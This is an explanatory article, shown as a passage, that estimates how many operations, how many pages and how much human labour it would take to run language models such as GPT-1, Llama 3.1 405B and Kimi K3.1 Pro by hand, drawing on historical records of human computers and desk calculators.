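# Running a large language model by hand: how long it would take and how many mistakes people would make

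## What it means to run a language model by hand

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The program does an enormous number of multiplications and additions, along with some divisions, square roots and exponentials. A person with a pencil, enough paper and a printed copy of the model's numbers could do the same arithmetic and arrive at the same next word, and a large office of people could share the work.

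Philosophers considered this idea long before language models existed. In *The Chinese Room*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he did not understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* retells a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov in which 1,400 students in a stadium translate a Portuguese sentence by passing binary numbers to their neighbours. People also disagree about whether many ordinary minds, given enough time, could do whatever a stronger mind does, and a language model is a rare case where we can count the steps.

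### The arithmetic behind one word

A language model's input and output are made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, while a longer one such as "understanding" might be split into "under" and "standing". GPT-1, an early, small model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 40,478 tokens. Each token has a number, and the model works only with numbers.

The basic step fits on one line of paper. If the inputs are 3 and 2 and their weights are 0.4 and −0.1, the worker starts a running total at 0, multiplies 3 by 0.4, and adds the result, 1.2, to the total. The worker then multiplies 2 by −0.1 and adds the result, −0.2, to get a final total of 1.0, which is the output.

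The weights 0.4 and −0.1 are parameters: fixed numbers that stay the same whatever text comes in. (GPT-1 has about 117 million of them, and current models have far more.) The output 1.0 is an activation, a number the model computes on the way to its answer, and so are the 3 and the 2 if they came out of an earlier step. Different text gives different activations. One multiplication, with its product added to the running total, makes a multiply-add, so the example took two multiply-adds. Engineers count each of these as two floating-point operations, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. ("Floating-point" refers to the way computers store fractions, with a limited number of significant digits.)

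A forward pass is the whole calculation that leads from the text so far to the next token. weights.press' *The Chinese Room*, a booklet that borrows Searle's title, writes out the forward pass of GPT-1 as instructions for a person, to go with eighty printed volumes of parameters. It runs like this:

1. For each token in the text, the worker copies a list of 768 numbers out of a table, then adds a second list that depends on the token's position.
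2. The lists go through twelve blocks, one after another. In each block an attention step mixes into every token's list some of the numbers from earlier tokens, in proportions that the worker also has to calculate. A feed-forward step then stretches each list to 3,072 numbers, puts every number through a fixed curve, and shrinks the list back to 768.
3. The worker takes the last token's list and multiplies it against every row of the original table. This gives one score, called a logit, for each of the 40,478 tokens.
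4. The worker writes down the token with the highest score, adds it to the text, and begins again for the next one.

Almost all the work is repeating the two-weight sum above with longer lists of numbers. The rules are short, and *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives them for a GPT-style model in fewer than fifty lines of pseudocode, including the procedures for training and prompting it.

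Training a model is a very different job from running it. In training, a computer runs the model on a piece of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, works out how a small change in each parameter would alter that score, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the score. It repeats this many times across a huge body of text. A worker running a finished model by hand copies parameters out of the books and never changes them, so the work of running the model doesn't include the work of finding those parameters.

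### Why people can stand in for the machine

"Computer" was a job title before it was the name of a device, and Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the device by describing the job. The human computer follows fixed rules from a book and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". They have an unlimited supply of paper and may do the sums on a desk calculating machine, though Turing thought this unimportant.

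Turing then matched the parts of a digital computer to this clerk. The store corresponds to the clerk's paper, including the paper the rule book is written on. The executive unit performs the individual operations, and the control makes sure that the instructions are followed correctly and in order. A typical instruction is to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in position 4302, which anyone can do with numbered sheets of paper.

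People who follow rules can execute any program, largely because every program, however complicated, breaks down into steps from a short list: fetch a number, add, multiply, compare, go to a given instruction. A person can do each step and follow the instructions for which comes next, so they can work through the whole program if they have enough paper and patience. In a 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", Turing remarked that a man with paper, pencil and eraser, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine, meaning a single machine that can imitate any other digital computer once it has the right instructions. Turing called a person working this way a paper machine, and wrote a chess program for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the person running that program need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols are chess moves.

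Turing qualified his claim about universality with the words "considerations of speed apart". Speed is most of the problem in running a language model on paper. The rest is accuracy, since the argument depends on a clerk who never makes a mistake.

A clerk can make the random choices involved in generating text by throwing a die, or by reading digits from a printed table if somebody wants to repeat the run later. Many systems pick the next token by a weighted lottery among the high-scoring tokens, after the arithmetic is done. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that the forward computation is deterministic, while the text that comes out may be random unless the system always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding) or draws its random numbers from a fixed seed. Turing had already described computers with an instruction to throw a die.

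Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine departs from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which it works as designed but outputs a false sentence. If GPT-1 would have given the wrong capital of Australia, a clerk who runs it correctly will give the same wrong answer, which is an error of conclusion. The clerk's own mistakes, such as dropping a minus sign or misreading a digit, are errors of functioning, and those are the ones to count.

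### Formulas for labour and mistakes

Let N be the number of operations, t the seconds that one operation takes, and p the error rate, which is the share of operations that a person gets wrong. Then:

labour = N × t

expected mistakes = N × p

chance of no mistake at all = (1 − p)^N

The last line is the chance of getting one operation right, 1 − p, raised to the power N. When p is small, this is very nearly e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of mistakes. N, t and p must all refer to the same unit of work. If N counts multiply-adds, t must be the time for the multiplication and the addition together, and p the chance of a mistake in either.

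Suppose, for illustration, that a job has a million operations and each takes five seconds. The labour is five million seconds. A work-year of 2,000 hours has 7.2 million seconds, so the job is about 0.7 of a work-year for one person, or about three and a half eight-hour days for fifty people if the work divides cleanly. The mistakes depend on the error rate:

| Error rate | Expected mistakes in a million operations | Chance of no mistake |
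|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | less than 1 in 10^434 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

Labour grows in proportion to the number of operations, N, so doubling N doubles the wages. The chance of finishing without a mistake shrinks exponentially as N grows. Even an extraordinarily careful worker, who makes one mistake in 100,000 operations, would almost never finish this job without one.

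The formula for the expected number of mistakes holds even if mistakes come in clumps, as long as p is the correct average. The formula for the chance of no mistakes, (1 − p)^N, also assumes that mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because people get tired, or misunderstand a rule and misapply it all afternoon. Clumping makes a run without mistakes more likely. If ten mistakes are expected but they always come in bursts of ten, the expected number of bursts is one, and the chance of no mistakes is about 37% instead of 1 in 22,000. So (1 − p)^N is too pessimistic when mistakes clump, but for a job of realistic size the corrected chance is usually still negligible.

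### What would count as getting it right

A hand calculation can be faithful to the machine by reproducing every number, choosing the same token, or producing text of the same quality. How many mistakes are too many depends heavily on which of these standards we use.

Even workers who make no mistakes can get different numbers, because rounded addition depends on the order of the terms. Suppose they keep three significant digits and have to add 1,230, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Computers have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces it to the way servers process many users' requests together in a batch, because the size of the batch changes the order in which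 the chips add numbers. When the order is fixed, the machine produces exactly the same bits every time. A team that wanted to match every number would therefore need one particular machine run as its reference, along with that run's rounding rules and order of addition. The weights.press volumes aren't precise enough for this, since they print the parameters to only six decimal places. The booklet's promise that a careful reader will get "the same output as the machine" makes sense only for the word produced at the end.

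Choosing the same token tolerates much more error, because the final step picks the highest score, and a small disturbance changes which score that is only if the top two nearly tie. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a model with half a billion parameters over 32,640 next-token choices, once with each text alone and once in batches of 32. The choice changed 62 times, always among the 1,405 choices where the top two scores lay within 0.05 of each other. Carrying more digits also helps. When they compared number formats, the choice changed 320 times with a format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, 45 times with one that keeps slightly more than three, and never with one that keeps about seven. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise found almost no variation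 with the seven-digit format across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size.

Sixty-two changes in 32,640 choices is a rate of 0.19%, but the chance of a difference grows with the length of the text. If changes occurred independently at that rate, a reply of 1,000 tokens would have about a 15% chance of matching completely. After the first difference, each text continues from different words, so the two tend to stay different. Thinking Machines asked a large model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the company kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 replies were identical. A request for "the same token"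 therefore needs to specify whether it means the next token or the whole reply.

The argument for the loosest demand, text of the same quality, is that different answers can both be true, as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared runs of the same models in two sixteen-bit number formats. Between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test, gave different token sequences. When one model's two versions wrote short programs, the programs agreed on passing or failing for 97.6% of problems, although the token sequences agreed for only 26.2%. On school mathematics problems, the same model's final answer switched between right and wrong on 19% of prompts. A rounding difference can thus leave a model about as good as before on average and still change a particular answer. Quality has to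 be judged over many answers, so a team that produced a single page could not show that it had met this demand.

Turing had a version of this idea in 1950. He wrote that a digital computer could not predict exactly what value of π a differential analyser, a calculating machine with continuously moving parts, would print. But the computer could give "the right sort of answer" by choosing at random among values like 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with suitable probabilities.

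The formula (1 − p)^N gives the chance of a run with no slips, which is roughly what matching every number requires. The chance of getting the same token, or text of the same quality, is at least this high, because a run with mistakes can still produce either. How much higher depends on how big the mistakes are. These experiments involved only rounding differences in the last digits a computer keeps, but a clerk who misplaces a decimal point by one place changes a number tenfold.

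## How many multiplications and additions one token requires

Labour and expected mistakes both grow with N, the number of operations. For one token, N depends almost entirely on the sizes of the model's parameter tables, so anyone with a description of the model can calculate N without running the model. GPT-1, from 2018, is a good first example because its blocks do the same jobs as those of much larger current models.

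### The weight tables of GPT-1

Each of GPT-1's twelve blocks has four large tables of weights, called matrices. The worker uses each table to turn one list of numbers into another.

The first table has 768 rows, one for each number in a token's list, and 2,304 columns. The worker writes 2,304 zeros on a sheet, multiplies every weight in row 1 by the first number in the token's list, and adds each product to the number in the matching place on the sheet. The worker then does the same with row 2 and the second number, and so on down to row 768. Each weight is used in exactly one multiply-add, so the number of multiply-adds equals the number of weights, which is 768 × 2,304 = 1,769,472. The other three tables work the same way.

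| Table | What comes out | Rows × columns | Multiply-adds | Printed pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, input | three lists of 768 numbers | 768 × 2,304 | 1,769,472 | 885 |
| Attention, output | one list of 768 | 768 × 768 | 589,824 | 295 |
| Feed-forward, stretching | one list of 3,072 | 768 × 3,072 | 2,359,296 | 1,180 |
| Feed-forward, shrinking | one list of 768 | 3,072 × 768 | 2,359,296 | 1,180 |
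| Whole block | | | 7,077,888 | about 3,540 |

Smaller jobs add a little, and the weights.press booklet puts a block at about 7.09 million multiplications. Twelve blocks make 85 million.

Scoring the 40,478 possible next tokens, at 768 multiply-adds each, takes another 31,087,104 multiply-adds, more than a quarter of the total. That total is about 116 million multiply-adds, or 232 million floating-point operations if multiplications and additions count separately.

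### The steps between the tables

The tables do nothing but multiply and add. Between them come four procedures that a clerk would have to learn separately.

The first is attention, the only place where one token's numbers affect another's. The first table in the block gives each token a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The worker compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then mixes their values in proportion to how well the keys match. *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a small example in which the query is (−1, 1, −2). One earlier token has the key (1, 2, −1) and the value (0, 3, 1, 2), and another has the key (−2, 1, 1) and the value (2, −2, 0, 1).

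1. Multiply the query by each key, place by place, and add up. The scores are −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.
2. Turn the scores into shares that sum to one. The example uses powers of two for simplicity: 2³ = 8 and 2¹ = 2, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2.
3. Add up the values in those shares: 0.8 × (0, 3, 1, 2) + 0.2 × (2, −2, 0, 1) = (0.4, 2.0, 0.8, 1.8).

In GPT-1, the worker splits the query, key and value each into twelve portions of 64 numbers, called heads. The worker does a separate attention calculation for each head, and also divides every score by 8, the square root of 64. The worker then joins the twelve results end to end to make a list of 768 numbers again.

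Real models do the second step with softmax, which uses powers of e (about 2.718) instead of powers of two. The worker first subtracts the largest score from every score, which keeps the numbers small and leaves the shares unchanged. Scores of 3 and 1 become 0 and −2. Raising e to those powers gives 1 and 0.135, and dividing each by their sum, 1.135, gives shares of 0.88 and 0.12.

Normalisation brings a list of numbers back to a standard spread before it goes into the next table. Suppose the list is 2, 4, 4, 6. The mean is 4, and subtracting it leaves −2, 0, 0, 2. Their squares add up to 8, the average of the squares is 2, and the square root of 2 is 1.41. Dividing by 1.41 gives −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41. The worker then multiplies each number by one printed parameter and adds a second. In GPT-1, the worker does this twice per block, on 768 numbers each time.

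The last procedure is the activation function, a fixed curve that the worker applies to each of the 3,072 numbers in the stretched list. GPT-1's curve, called GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Closer to zero, 1 becomes 0.84 and −1 becomes −0.16. Calculating each result takes about seven multiplications, a division and a power of e. Without a curve between them, the stretching and shrinking tables could be replaced by a single table, because multiplying by two fixed tables in a row is the same as multiplying by one.

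The tally in the weights.press booklet omits GELU, although each token requires it 36,864 times. Including it adds about 260,000 multiplications, or 0.2%. The powers of e are harder, because a clerk has to look them up in a printed table and interpolate. For a token that follows 500 others, GELU and attention together need about 109,000 powers of e. Even if each took as long as fifty multiply-adds, they would add less than 5% to the total time. Counting only multiply-adds is therefore a good approximation.

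A worker who always picks the top-scoring token can also skip the softmax over the vocabulary, since the highest score always gets the highest probability. Picking a token at random according to the probabilities requires the softmax, which adds 40,478 powers of e to the calculation.

### A general rule

Each weight in a table takes part in one multiply-add, so a model needs about one multiply-add per active parameter per token. GPT-1 has 117 million parameters and needs 116 million multiply-adds. The match is close partly because the model uses its vocabulary table twice. The worker copies one row from the table at the start, which requires no arithmetic, and multiplies by every row at the end.

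Attention adds a cost that does not depend on the number of parameters. The computer scientist William Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, gives the cost of one more token as 12d² + 2nd multiply-adds per block, where d is the length of a token's list and n is the number of tokens in the text so far. The 12 is the four tables again: 3d² for queries, keys and values, d² for the attention output, and 4d² each for stretching and shrinking. With d = 768 the formula reproduces the 7,077,888 in the table above. The 2nd is the attention itself, d multiply-adds to compare the query with each key and d more to mix in each value. For a model with L blocks:

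multiply-adds for one token ≈ active parameters + 2 × L × d × n

In GPT-1 the last term comes to 18,432 for every token of text. The text can't exceed 512 tokens, so it never passes 9.4 million, about 8% of the rest. (The booklet's tally is for a text of one token, where the term is negligible.)

Attention takes as much work as all the tables in the blocks when 2nd = 12d², or n = 6d. At a tenth of that length, it takes a tenth as much work as the tables. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has lists of 16,384 numbers, so attention adds a tenth to the work at about 10,000 tokens and doubles it at about 98,000, roughly the length of a novel. Attention adds very little work for a question and a short answer.

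Developers have been working to reduce the part of the work that grows with the length of the text. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that uses a quick preliminary scoring to pick out a limited number of earlier entries, then does the full calculation only on those. Lengthening the text from about 4,000 tokens to a million raises the work for one token by only a quarter. That figure counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a sixteen-bit one, which fits chips better than hand calculation, but the growth is clearly far slower than the plain formula would give. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing set of keys and values in 69 of its 93 layers (another word for blocks).

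### Reading a prompt and adding a token

The count so far covers running one token through the blocks. Every token in the prompt has to go through them, because attention at the last token uses keys and values from all the earlier ones. The vocabulary has to be scored only for the last token.

For a 500-token prompt in GPT-1, the tables require 500 × 84.9 million, or 42.5 billion, multiply-adds, and attention requires another 2.3 billion. The vocabulary adds 31 million, so the first new token takes 44.8 billion in total, nearly 400 times the 116 million that the tables and vocabulary require for a single token.

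The next token takes much less arithmetic if the workers have kept their papers. Each token's numbers in GPT-1 depend only on that token and earlier ones, so adding a token doesn't change the old keys and values. The workers run only the new token through the tables, compare its queries with the stored keys, and mix the stored values, which takes about 125 million multiply-adds in total. Starting over would take about 360 times as many. Engineers call the stored keys and values a KV cache, and practically every commercial system uses one.

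Two popular descriptions leave out the cache. The instructions from weights.press send the reader back to the first rule after each word, with the text one token longer. A twenty-token reply to a one-token prompt then takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 trips through the blocks, instead of the 20 needed with a cache. *A Full Description of an LLM* gives a figure of 810 trillion floating-point operations, or 405 trillion multiply-adds, for processing a 1,000-token text with Llama 3.1 405B, and then describes repeating the whole process for token 1,001. That figure is right for reading the text, but with the earlier results on file, token 1,001 needs only about a thousandth as many operations.

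Press calculates that a model with 6.7 billion parameters needs about 15 trillion multiply-adds to process a full context of 2,048 tokens, and about 7 billion to add one more token.

Filing has its own price, in paper. As *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) sets out, a standard model stores two lists per token in every block. For GPT-1 that makes 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers a token, or nine pages at the booklet's density. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 2,060 pages a token on the same plan, but Meta's designers let 128 queries share 8 keys and 8 values, which cuts it to 129. DeepSeek went further. Its V4.1-Flash model keeps 890 bytes per token for the whole length of the text, enough for at most 1,780 four-bit numbers, which would fit on a single page. (It also keeps a fixed amount for the most recent tokens.)

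The same model does less arithmetic to read a prompt token than to write a new one. In an ordinary model, the keys and values for block 30 come from the numbers that reach block 30, so every prompt token must pass through the 29 blocks below. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the stored keys and values for the upper twenty layers come directly from the output of the lower twenty, so most prompt tokens can stop halfway. A prompt token uses 8 billion parameters, compared with 16 billion for a token the model writes.

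### Larger models

In a dense model, such as GPT-1 or Llama 3.1 405B, each token requires one multiply-add for essentially every weight. We can check this for Llama from its dimensions. Its attention tables hold 570 million weights per layer, according to *A Full Description of an LLM*. The feed-forward part expands each list from 16,384 numbers to 53,248 and then reduces it back to 16,384, using three tables of 872 million weights each. Each layer therefore has 3.19 billion weights, and the 126 layers together have 402 billion. Scoring the 128,256 tokens of the vocabulary takes another 2.1 billion multiply-adds, so one token requires about 404 billion.

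The largest open models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models, in which most blocks have many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of one large one. The worker first multiplies the token's list by a small extra table, the router, to get a score for each expert, and then uses only the experts with the highest scores for that token.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's published description, lists 896 experts, of which 16 process each token, plus 2 shared experts that process every token. Each expert takes in 3,584 numbers and reduces them to 3,072. If each expert has three tables, as is usual, it holds 33 million weights, and the experts across all layers hold 2.72 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion. The 16 experts chosen in each layer hold about 49 billion in total. The rest of the 104 billion active parameters must lie mostly in the parts that every token uses, such as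 attention.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The article reported the release of the weights in November 2026. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, unveiled its M4 model on 3 December. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. MiniMax had only promised to release the weights, so nobody outside the company could have printed them yet.

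DeepSeek's largest open model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Its newest is the smaller V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) announced it in September and began moving V4-Pro's users onto it until a V4.1-Pro is ready. The company was still running V4.1-Flash for large numbers of users on 1 December, according to *国产算力换挡提速* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

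| Model | Total parameters | Multiply-adds for one new token | Pages to print it | Pages in use for one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117 million | 116 million | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| A dense model with 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 8 billion | 4 million | 4 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 404 billion | 203 million | 202 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 16 billion | 374 million | 8 million |
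| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 million | 25 million |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 1.4 billion | 33 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.4 billion | 52 million |

The multiply-add counts exclude the attention term, and the page counts assume 2,000 numbers per page. The total for V4.1-Flash includes 196 billion parameters in Engram, a memory from which the model fetches a few entries per token, much as it fetches a row from the vocabulary table.

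Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, requires by far the most arithmetic per token of any model in the table, although three of the others have about four to seven times as many parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro requires a quarter as much, and V4.1-Flash a twenty-fifth. So the arithmetic per token has fallen while the models have improved, but the number of tokens per answer has risen. Kimi K3 always writes out its reasoning before it replies, and each token of that reasoning takes as much arithmetic as a token of the answer.

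Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading closed models. Press offers an illustrative guess that the best models of 2025 have 400 to 800 billion parameters and need one to two trillion multiply-adds to add a token to a text of 100,000 tokens or more. Attention accounts for roughly half of those multiply-adds. The guess assumes that the models are dense and use standard attention. Dropping only one of those assumptions would cut the figure by about half at most. But the newest open models combine a mixture of experts with cheaper attention, and if the closed models do the same, the guess could be several times too high. People outside those companies can't defend an estimate much narrower than tens of billions to a trillion or so multiply-adds per token.

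### Number formats that save multiplications

The pencil work in a multiply-add depends on how many digits the numbers have. Multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36 single-digit products before any adding, while multiplying a six-digit number by a one-digit number takes six. GPT-1's parameters, printed to six decimal places, are at the laborious end of this range. Current models often use much shorter numbers, and with the shortest, workers can skip most of the multiplying.

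Kimi K3 uses a format called MXFP4, in which each weight takes up four bits. Four bits allow sixteen codes, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. If the activation is 0.73, its product with any weight can only be 0, 0.365, 0.73, 1.095, 1.46, 2.19, 2.92 or 4.38, or the negative of one of these. The worker writes these products on a strip of paper once. For each multiply-add, the worker then reads the weight, finds its product on the strip and adds it to the running total.

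The saving is large because each activation is multiplied by so many weights. In GPT-1's first table, the worker multiplies each number in the token's list by a row of 2,304 weights. About 65,000 activations enter GPT-1's tables for one token. If GPT-1 had four-bit weights, the worker would calculate sixteen products for each activation, which is about a million multiplications instead of 116 million, but would still have to do all 116 million additions.

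Sixteen values are too few on their own, because some groups of weights in a model are much smaller than others. MXFP4 therefore gives each group of 32 weights a shared scale factor, a power of two that multiplies them all. The worker adds up 32 looked-up products, multiplies the sum by the scale factor, and adds the result to the main total. This adds one multiplication for every 32 weights, or 3.6 million in the GPT-1 example, and raises the total to about 4.7 million multiplications, 4% of the original number.

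The activations can be short as well. Moonshot AI lists an eight-bit format for Kimi K3's activations, which allows at most 256 codes. With sixteen possible weights there are only 256 × 16 = 4,096 products, before scale factors, that could ever come up in such a table. They fit on little more than two printed pages, and one copy per desk would serve for the entire run. Clerks using it would not be cutting corners, either. Moonshot trained the model with these formats from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the short numbers are part of the model as released. (Rounding a model that its makers trained with longer numbers is a different matter, since it can change the output.)

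Attention multiplies activations by other activations, not by the sixteen possible weight values. The strip of products still works if the stored keys and values are also short numbers, and DeepSeek keeps the main ones for V4.1-Flash in a four-bit format.

The extreme case is a model with ternary weights, which are all −1, 0 or 1. Microsoft released one in 2025, BitNet b1.58 2B4T, with about two billion parameters. If the activations are 3, 2 and 5 and the weights are 1, 0 and −1, the worker adds the 3, skips the 2 and subtracts the 5, for a total of −2. The worker no longer multiplies inside the tables, but still has to multiply each finished total by a scale factor for the whole table and do ordinary arithmetic between tables. These steps are a small fraction of the work for one token.

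None of these formats reduces the number of additions, except that a worker using ternary weights skips the zeros. One pass through a 104-billion-parameter model still requires looking up about 104 billion numbers and adding each to a running total, and the worker could read the wrong line at any lookup. Short formats can make each step quicker and perhaps less prone to error.

### How much paper

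A page of the weights.press edition holds 2,000 numbers, in 16 columns and 125 rows. GPT-1 fills 58,000 pages, which make up eighty volumes of about 730 pages each. At the same density, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 280,000 volumes and Kimi K3.1 Pro about 1.9 million.

Short formats also reduce the number of pages, since a weight like −0.123456 takes nine characters to print and a four-bit weight takes one. Printing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights as single characters, along with their scale factors, would cut the total from 1.4 billion pages to about 170 million. The office would need all of them within reach, even though one token uses less than 4% of the weights, because the router may send the next token to different experts.

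The order of the numbers matters almost as much as their quantity. The edition prints each table row by row, and a row of GPT-1's first table takes up more than a page. A worker who follows the rows opens 885 pages in order, but has to keep 2,304 running totals on paper and update each one 768 times. If the worker instead finished one total at a time, a calculator could hold the running sum, and the worker would write down only the 2,304 results. But the weights for each total are on 768 different pages, so the worker would have to find a page 1.77 million times. Printing the table by columns would let the worker go through the pages in order and still finish one total at a time, so an office planning a long run would surely do that first.

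The working also takes up paper. The finished lists for one token in GPT-1 contain about 207,000 numbers, which would fit on the booklet's recommended minimum of 2,000 blank sheets at about a hundred numbers per sheet. That is enough only if the running totals stay in the calculator or get rubbed out. Writing down all 116 million running totals, so that somebody could later find where a mistake was made, would take more than a million sheets for a single token.

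## How fast and how accurately human computers worked

To turn a count of operations into labour, we need t, the number of seconds one operation takes. Nobody has hired people to multiply a language model's weights, so we have to estimate t from historical records. From the 1790s to the 1940s, governments, observatories and armies paid people to do very similar arithmetic, and some of them recorded how long it took and how often the answers were wrong.

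### Adding and multiplying with a pen

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares machines with a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. Nordhaus took his data on manual calculation from a booklet by the adding-machine company Burroughs, estimates by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and his own tests.

Multiplying two five-digit numbers requires 25 single-digit multiplications, so 80 seconds is about 3 seconds for each, including the time spent adding the results. The 7-second sum took 1.4 seconds per column. We can use these rates to estimate times for shorter numbers.

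The 1909 Burroughs booklet includes a test of addition alone. A clerk paid eight dollars a week took nine minutes to list and add a long column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. Nordhaus compares the column to one of 50 numbers with three to six digits each, which works out to about 11 seconds per number by hand and 2 by machine. Burroughs was selling the machine, so it had an incentive to show a slow clerk. Still, 11 seconds to write down and add a number is fairly close to Nordhaus's 7 seconds for the addition alone.

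An abacus user's speed depended heavily on skill. In Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry competed against the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan. Each had to add 50 numbers of three to six digits. The abacus user averaged 75 seconds (1.5 per number) and the calculator operator 120 (2.4 per number), and the abacus user won four of the five contests. An office could not hire only champions, however, and Nordhaus calculated from Japanese licensing examinations of the 1950s that an abacus user with the lowest grade of licence was only about 10% faster than someone with a pen.

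Nordhaus treats all figures from before 1945 as subject to large errors, and found that estimates for the early machines differed by as much as a factor of three. The hand speeds also come from short tests. A clerk who can do one multiplication in 80 seconds won't necessarily do 360 in an eight-hour day.

### Desk calculators

The best figure for a whole working day comes from Engineering Research Associates' *High-Speed Computing Devices* (1950), a handbook that grew out of a report to the US Navy's research office. It covers the electric desk calculators that most professional computers were using by then. In eight hours, a good operator could calculate 400 products of two ten-digit numbers or 1,000 sums. That is 72 seconds per product and 29 per sum, including the time to write down each answer and make some elementary checks. The handbook calls the figure for products conservative.

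The machine took only 10 to 12 seconds of this time, even in the slowest case, which was multiplying 9,999,999,999 by itself. The operator spent the other minute entering up to twenty digits on the keys, copying out an answer of up to twenty digits, and checking. Most of that minute is saved if the numbers are short and the answer stays in the machine.

Both conditions hold for a language model. A desk calculator multiplied by repeatedly adding the same number into a register, a row of dials that showed the result. If the operator didn't clear the dials, the machine added the next product to the last one, which is a multiply-add. Some Monroe calculators could also hold one multiplier and reuse it, which the handbook recommends for computing Kx + y. In a language model, K would be the activation, x the weight and y the running total.

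The same handbook has enough data to estimate the time for short numbers. An experienced operator could punch 125 cards an hour with 80 digits on each, which is 10,000 keystrokes an hour, or a little under three a second. Entering a six-digit weight and a four-digit activation at that rate takes 3.6 seconds. The machine takes about two more seconds, since the average digit takes four or five turns and the common machines made 500 to 650 turns a minute. With a few seconds to find the place on the page and clear the keys, a multiply-add takes roughly 10 seconds. This estimate is calculated from measured parts, and a real office might well be slower.

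A faster machine would help only a little. The Marchant calculator made 1,350 turns a minute and let the operator enter the next digit while it was still working on the last. Operators did more multiplications per hour because they spent less time waiting, but some found the machine more tiresome over long periods.

### Firing tables

The largest body of experience with long calculations comes from making artillery firing tables, booklets that give gunners the angle to use for a given range, with corrections for wind, temperature and so on. For each table, human computers had to work out the paths of many shells step by step, because the equations for air resistance had no exact solution.

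Accounts of the ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army paid for to speed up these calculations, differ on how long it took to work out one shell's path by hand. Weik's *The ENIAC Story* (1961) gives about 20 hours for a skilled person with a desk calculator to work out a 60-second flight. The University of Pennsylvania's web page *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours, and the American Physical Society's article *December 1945* gives 40. Weik is the closest to a first-hand source because he worked at the Ballistic Research Laboratories in Aberdeen, Maryland, where the Army made its firing tables, but he was writing some fifteen years after the war.

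The laboratory's differential analyzer, a machine that solved the same equations with rotating shafts and discs, provides an independent check on these figures. Bullynck (2015), in *Programming men and machines*, a history of the computing work at Aberdeen, says the analyzer was about fifty times as fast as a human computer, not counting setup time. It took 15 minutes per path according to Weik, and about 20 according to *Faster, Faster*, a book chapter on the ENIAC. At that ratio, a person would have needed about 12.5 to 17 hours, so 12 and 20 hours are both believable and 40 looks high.

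Much of the disagreement probably comes from people calculating different things. *Analog Computers* lists several European figures from the 1930s. One expert allowed 12 hours for a normal path, with an accuracy of 4% in the range. Another reduced the time to 3 or 4 hours by using dividers to measure some intermediate steps off prepared curves. Other methods of the same accuracy took 10 to 20 hours. The Swiss army's testing section at Thun reported an average of 45 hours for an exact calculation. Hours per path are therefore a poor guide to seconds per operation unless we know how many operations each path required.

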